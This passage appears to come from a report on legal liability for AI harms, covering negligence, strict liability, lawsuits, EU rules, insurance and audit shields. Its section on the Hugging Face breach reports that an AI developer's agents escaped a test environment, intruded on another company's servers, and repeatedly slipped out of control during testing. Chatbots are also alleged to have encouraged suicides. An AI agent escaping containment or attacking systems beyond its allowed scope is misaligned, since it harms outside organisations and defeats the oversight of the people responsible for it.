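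A company owes a duty of reasonable care to everyone it foreseeably puts at risk, including people who never used its product and have no contract with it, as an article in Lawfare explains. But these people can't switch to a competitor, and they may never learn that a model was involved. The developer may also deny that it owed them a duty. A woman suing over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. OpenAI replied that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

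Finally, a company can't pay more than it has. If a developer worth $5 billion caused $100 billion of damage, s could not be above 5%. Once a disaster is big enough to bankrupt the company, it also has no financial reason to stop the damage from growing.

These discounts multiply. If half of the victims learn that a model harmed them, half of those can prove it, and those who prove it recover 80% of their losses, then s = 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.2. A developer that expected these hypothetical numbers would pay at most $200,000 for the test in the example.

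### Negligence, strict liability and product liability

The rules courts apply can raise or lower s. They differ most in what a victim must prove and in who pays for accidents that happen despite good testing.

| | Negligence | Strict liability | Product liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the victim must prove | The developer was careless, and this caused the harm | The developer's activity caused the harm | The product had a defect, and this caused the harm |
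| Who bears harm that careful testing would not have prevented | Victims | The developer | Victims, unless the product was still defective |
| Main argument for it | Careful developers can offer useful products without fear of ruin | The developer pays for every risk it creates | Courts examine the product instead of the company's conduct |
| Main weakness | The evidence of carelessness is inside the company | It may discourage useful products | Courts may disagree about what counts as a defect, or a product |

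In the example, a 1% chance of a $100 million harm remains after the test, which is an average loss of $1 million. Under negligence, the victims bear that loss if the developer took reasonable care. Under strict liability, the developer must pay for it, which gives it a reason to look for further tests that no court would have thought to require, or to delay the release.

Negligence law can still improve testing. The law professor Ryan Calo told Axios that it can push AI companies toward stronger controls, as it has in computer security. But nobody has settled what reasonable testing of a large model involves. Testing also creates evidence against a developer that finds a fault and releases the model anyway, while a developer that never tested may plead ignorance. Negligence law can therefore discourage testing unless courts treat failing to test as careless.

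Several scholars would keep negligence but make it easier to prove. Abungu (2026) wants clear, claimant-friendly categories for when a developer owes a duty of care, leaving the detailed inquiry to whether the developer was careless and whether that caused the harm. Ramakrishnan, in the Yale Journal on Regulation, proposes a "malfunction doctrine" that would let a jury hear a case without further evidence of carelessness if a model did something that closely resembled a crime or clearly fell short of the safety people could legitimately expect. Similarly, Anat Lior, another law professor, told Axios that when a self-driving car runs a red light, a court can infer fault without inspecting the software.

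In the classic case on strict liability, from the 1860s, water from an English mill owner's new reservoir flooded a neighbor's mine through old shafts. The House of Lords made the mill owner pay, even though he had not known that the shafts led there. UK Human Rights Blog's *Leaky sandboxes and bursting reservoirs* (2026) compares the escaping water to an AI agent that gets out of a test environment. Later courts narrowed the rule, so the owner must have been able to foresee the type of harm, but not how it would happen. A company that tests agents on hacking could hardly deny that it foresaw this type of harm.

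The forum post *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI* proposes treating a company as if it had itself done whatever its AI did. It argues that companies otherwise invest in paperwork that makes them look blameless. Porcaro's *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* proposes putting advanced AI in the same legal category as activities such as blasting, for which US courts already impose strict liability.

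Calo thinks US courts are unlikely to impose strict liability under current law if they see AI as socially useful. One economic argument for such reluctance is that a company selling medical advice for $20 a month collects only a small part of the benefit when the advice saves a life. If it had to pay for every death its advice caused, it might withdraw a model that saved far more people than it harmed. Strict liability also leaves open which company should pay when one trains an open-weight model, another hosts it and a third builds an agent on it.

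### Weil's case for stronger liability

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, made the best-known case for stronger rules in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). He argues that because nobody could collect full damages after a large enough disaster, courts have to award damages for that risk earlier, when a smaller accident reveals it.

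Weil would make developers of advanced AI strictly liable, require them to carry insurance, and add punitive damages when a smaller accident could easily have been a catastrophe. In simplified form:

extra damages = expected harm that nobody could collect ÷ chance of the smaller accident

Suppose a model has a one in 10,000 chance of causing a $100 billion disaster, which is an expected loss of $10 million. It also has a 10% chance of causing a smaller, related accident, after which the developer would owe an extra $100 million. Before releasing the model, the developer would count this as an expected cost of $10 million, equal to the expected loss that the disaster risk imposes on everyone else.

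Weil's reasoning is sound, but a court would have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that has never happened. The US Supreme Court has also said that punitive damages of more than nine times the actual damage will rarely be constitutional. If the smaller accident did $1 million of damage, Weil's method would call for 100 times that amount. The method also does nothing if the catastrophe happens before any smaller accident.

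### Lawsuits against Character.AI and OpenAI

In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, whose app lets people chat with invented characters, after her 14-year-old son's suicide. She alleged that the app had drawn him into a harmful relationship with a chatbot. The company argued that the right to free speech protected the chatbot's words. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida declined to accept that argument at that early stage and let most of the claims continue. The judge also allowed product liability claims about the app's design rather than the ideas in its conversations. In January 2026, Character.AI and its co-defendant Google agreed to settle this case and several others without disclosing the terms.

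In May 2025, a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in an early defamation case. ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzlement. OpenAI won partly because it had warned users about errors and Walters had no evidence of what a more careful company would have done. Few victims could produce such evidence, since they would need to know how the industry tests its models.

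The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old, sued OpenAI in August 2025 after his suicide. They alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged him and that OpenAI had cut short its safety tests of GPT-4o to beat a rival to market. OpenAI replied that Raine had broken its terms of use by getting around safeguards, and that ChatGPT had directed him more than 100 times to seek help.

Axios counted a dozen lawsuits against OpenAI by August 2026 over deaths, mental distress and danger to the public. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general and five sets of private claimants sued the company within a week in October. The states filed separate suits that shared lawyers and long passages of text. Tech Justice Law (2026), a legal nonprofit, announced three negligence suits that month, one over the death of a 15-year-old. British Columbia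 has also sued, alleging that OpenAI failed to report violent activity by a user who later carried out a school shooting.

These are allegations, and most have not come to trial. Settlements compensate some families but set no precedent, and when the terms are secret, other developers can't tell what similar harm would cost them. State lawsuits are better suited to small losses spread over many people, because an attorney general can sue even when no single victim has lost enough to make hiring a lawyer worthwhile.

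### The EU's new product rules

The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers software, including AI systems, that companies put on the market from December 9, 2026. A victim doesn't have to prove carelessness, but does have to show that the product was less safe than people are entitled to expect. UK Human Rights Blog notes that this requirement can raise some of the same questions as a negligence case.

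Under the directive, a court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence once a claim looks plausible. If the company refuses, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage, the court presumes that the product was defective. Courts can also presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claim is likely to be true. A company can't use contract terms to escape this liability.

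Only individuals can claim compensation, and only for death, injury (including medically recognized psychological harm), property damage, and the loss or corruption of data they did not use for work. These rules do not compensate a job applicant rejected by a biased model or a business whose servers were attacked by an AI agent.

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on fault. It would have eased the burden of proof for a wider range of AI harms, including harms to businesses, but the Commission withdrew it in 2025 after governments and legislators failed to agree. Victims of these harms still depend on each country's ordinary law. Britain has not updated its product liability law, which does not cover software.

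### Who bore the cost of the attack on Hugging Face

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers in July 2026, Hugging Face noticed the intrusion but didn't know whose agents they were. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described an attack that an AI agent system carried out from start to finish, and the company reported the intrusion to the police. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that OpenAI announced five days later that the models were its own. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* says the attack lasted about two and a half days. OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control of its agents only when Hugging Face told it.

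Hugging Face, the victim, paid for detecting the attack and for the first response. It had to stop the intrusion, work out what the agents had reached and contact anyone affected. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports that it also brought in outside specialists. Safeguards on other companies' models made the work harder. TechSpot's *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* (2026) reports that commercial AI tools refused to analyze the attack because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face instead used a Chinese open-weight model on its own computers to review more than 17,000 actions.

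OpenAI paid for repairing its test environment and for its own investigation. METR's donors presumably paid for its share of the outside review.

Hugging Face chose not to sue. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he believed OpenAI had no malicious intent. He asked OpenAI to publish full records of the agents' actions and to provide $100 million of computing power for building cyber defenses. *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had agreed to neither request by July 27. The computing power would have helped outside developers prevent future attacks, but it would not have compensated Hugging Face for this one.

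A claim for damages might have been difficult anyway. UK Human Rights Blog suggests that under English law OpenAI may not have been negligent if it could not reasonably have known about the weakness in its test environment. On that reasoning, a developer might escape liability for the first such accident, but a second would be much harder to excuse. The US federal anti-hacking law requires intent, and Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* reports, citing law firms, that no court has decided how to establish intent when a program acts without a human. In California, AB 316 bars a company from arguing that its AI caused the harm on its own, although the company can still dispute whether the harm was foreseeable.

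In September, a nonprofit called Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI, saying that the attack had forced the nonprofit to divert staff and money. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the nonprofit wants a court order against further break-ins and seeks no damages. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit".

California sued OpenAI in November. The state alleges that the attack was entirely foreseeable, that OpenAI missed or ignored warning signs in the preceding weeks, and that the company has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It argues that people and organizations that rely on the internet should not have to "bear the cost of protecting themselves" from unsafe experiments. This objection was also raised about dataset audits, but now it comes from a state government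 with the power to demand documents. Even so, the state says OpenAI has answered its subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted messages.

OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has found, according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). It also pointed to its published reports and strengthened safeguards. Anthropic's models have also broken into other organizations' systems, but OpenAI could still have been careless even if its competitors were too.

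Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that the state wants OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. The state also seeks civil penalties, which California's unfair competition law limits to $2,500 per violation. The total would be at most $200,000 if a court counted only the 80 incidents, but far larger if it counted each misled customer. Either way, the penalties would go to the government, so Hugging Face would still bear the cost of its own response even if OpenAI lost.

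### Insurance for AI harms

Insurance can make sure victims get paid when a developer or its customer can't afford to pay them, but it can also weaken the incentive to test. In the example, a fully insured developer that pays the same premium whether or not it runs the test has no financial reason to run it. The incentive returns if the insurer lowers the premium by more than $0.5 million for developers that run the test, but the insurer then has to be able to tell a good test from a bad one.

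Insurers have little past data for pricing AI risks, and some avoid them. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted an "absolute" AI exclusion for several kinds of business policy. Other insurers sell specialized AI cover. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018, and newer firms combine insurance with tests of the customer's AI.

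An insurance exclusion for AI harms may hurt small companies more than it hurts model developers. If a clinic's chatbot gives patients dangerous advice, the clinic's general liability policy may not pay. The clinic could go bankrupt, and the patients would then have to sue a developer they have no contract with.

Even the developers have limited insurance. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks, though one of the newspaper's sources put the figure much lower. Cover of $300 million would pay for the $100 million harm in the example, but only 0.3% of a $100 billion disaster.

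Nuclear power has had a similar problem since the 1950s, when insurers would not cover the worst accidents. Congress made plant operators buy as much private insurance as they could get and contribute to a shared pool after an accident. Together these now provide roughly $16 billion. In return, Congress limited the operators' liability, so victims of a larger accident would depend on further government help. A similar scheme for AI would guarantee victims some money and protect developers from the largest claims.

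### Legal shields for audited companies

Some proposals, such as the early version of California's SB 813, would protect a company from lawsuits if it passes an audit. Companies would volunteer to meet a higher standard of care, for instance on children's safety, in exchange for protection from some legal risk, according to Axios' *Bill spotlight*. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, which backed the bill, acknowledged that certified systems would still carry risk, but less than the industry standard. After the bill stalled in 2025, he said a new version would change the type of protection.

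Whether victims gain from this depends on what the developer would have done without it. The table again uses the $0.5 million test and assumes, for simplicity, that passing an audit gives complete protection. Costs are averages in millions of dollars.

| Situation | Does the developer run the good test? | Developer pays | Victims bear |
|---|---|---|---|
| s = 0.4, no shield | No | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| s = 0.4, shield for passing the good test | Yes | 0.5 | 1.0 |
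| s = 0.6, no shield | Yes | 1.1 | 0.4 |
| s = 0.6, shield for passing the good test | Yes | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Shield for passing a weak $0.1 million audit that prevents nothing | No | 0.1 | 2.0 |

When liability is weak, the shield can help everyone because it gives the developer a reason to run a test it would have skipped. If liability is already strong enough to make the developer test, the shield prevents no additional harm and shifts $0.6 million in losses from the developer to the victims. With a lax auditor, the developer pays $100,000 for protection and the victims bear the whole loss, so a developer that chooses its own auditor has a strong incentive to pick a lax one.

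The main objection to giving audited developers a legal shield is that victims would have to pay for any harm the audit failed to catch, even though the developer paid for the testing. The developer would also have less reason to keep looking for faults after the audit, when most people begin using the model.

In the US, regulatory approval can protect medical device makers from lawsuits more than it protects drug makers. Since a 2008 Supreme Court decision, patients generally can't sue under state law over the design of a high-risk device that has passed the Food and Drug Administration's full review. In 2009, the court let patients sue the makers of approved brand-name drugs for inadequate warnings. Legal protection is easiest to defend where the review is thorough, and AI audits fall far short of the standard of a drug or device review.

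Under a weaker shield, courts would presume that a certified company had been careful unless victims showed otherwise with evidence. That would be fairer to victims, but they would again need documents from inside the company. A court could also treat the audit as one piece of evidence, taking into account the auditor's quality and the questions the audit left out.

Legislators have less reason to offer companies a liability shield if the law already requires audits, as Illinois law will from 2028. Companies also don't always need a shield to support such a law. OpenAI, for example, has backed the audit requirement in the FRONTIER Act, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

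The June 2026 draft of federal legislation would have shielded independent verification organizations, which audit AI models, from liability, Zweifel-Keegan reports in *A view from DC*. Without a shield, an auditor that earns $1 million from an audit could face claims for billions after a disaster, and few firms would enter the business on those terms. But complete protection would remove one of the few penalties for careless auditing, and victims could not sue the auditor if the developer went bankrupt. Congress could instead protect auditors from claims over honest mistakes but leave them liable for ignoring evidence of danger.
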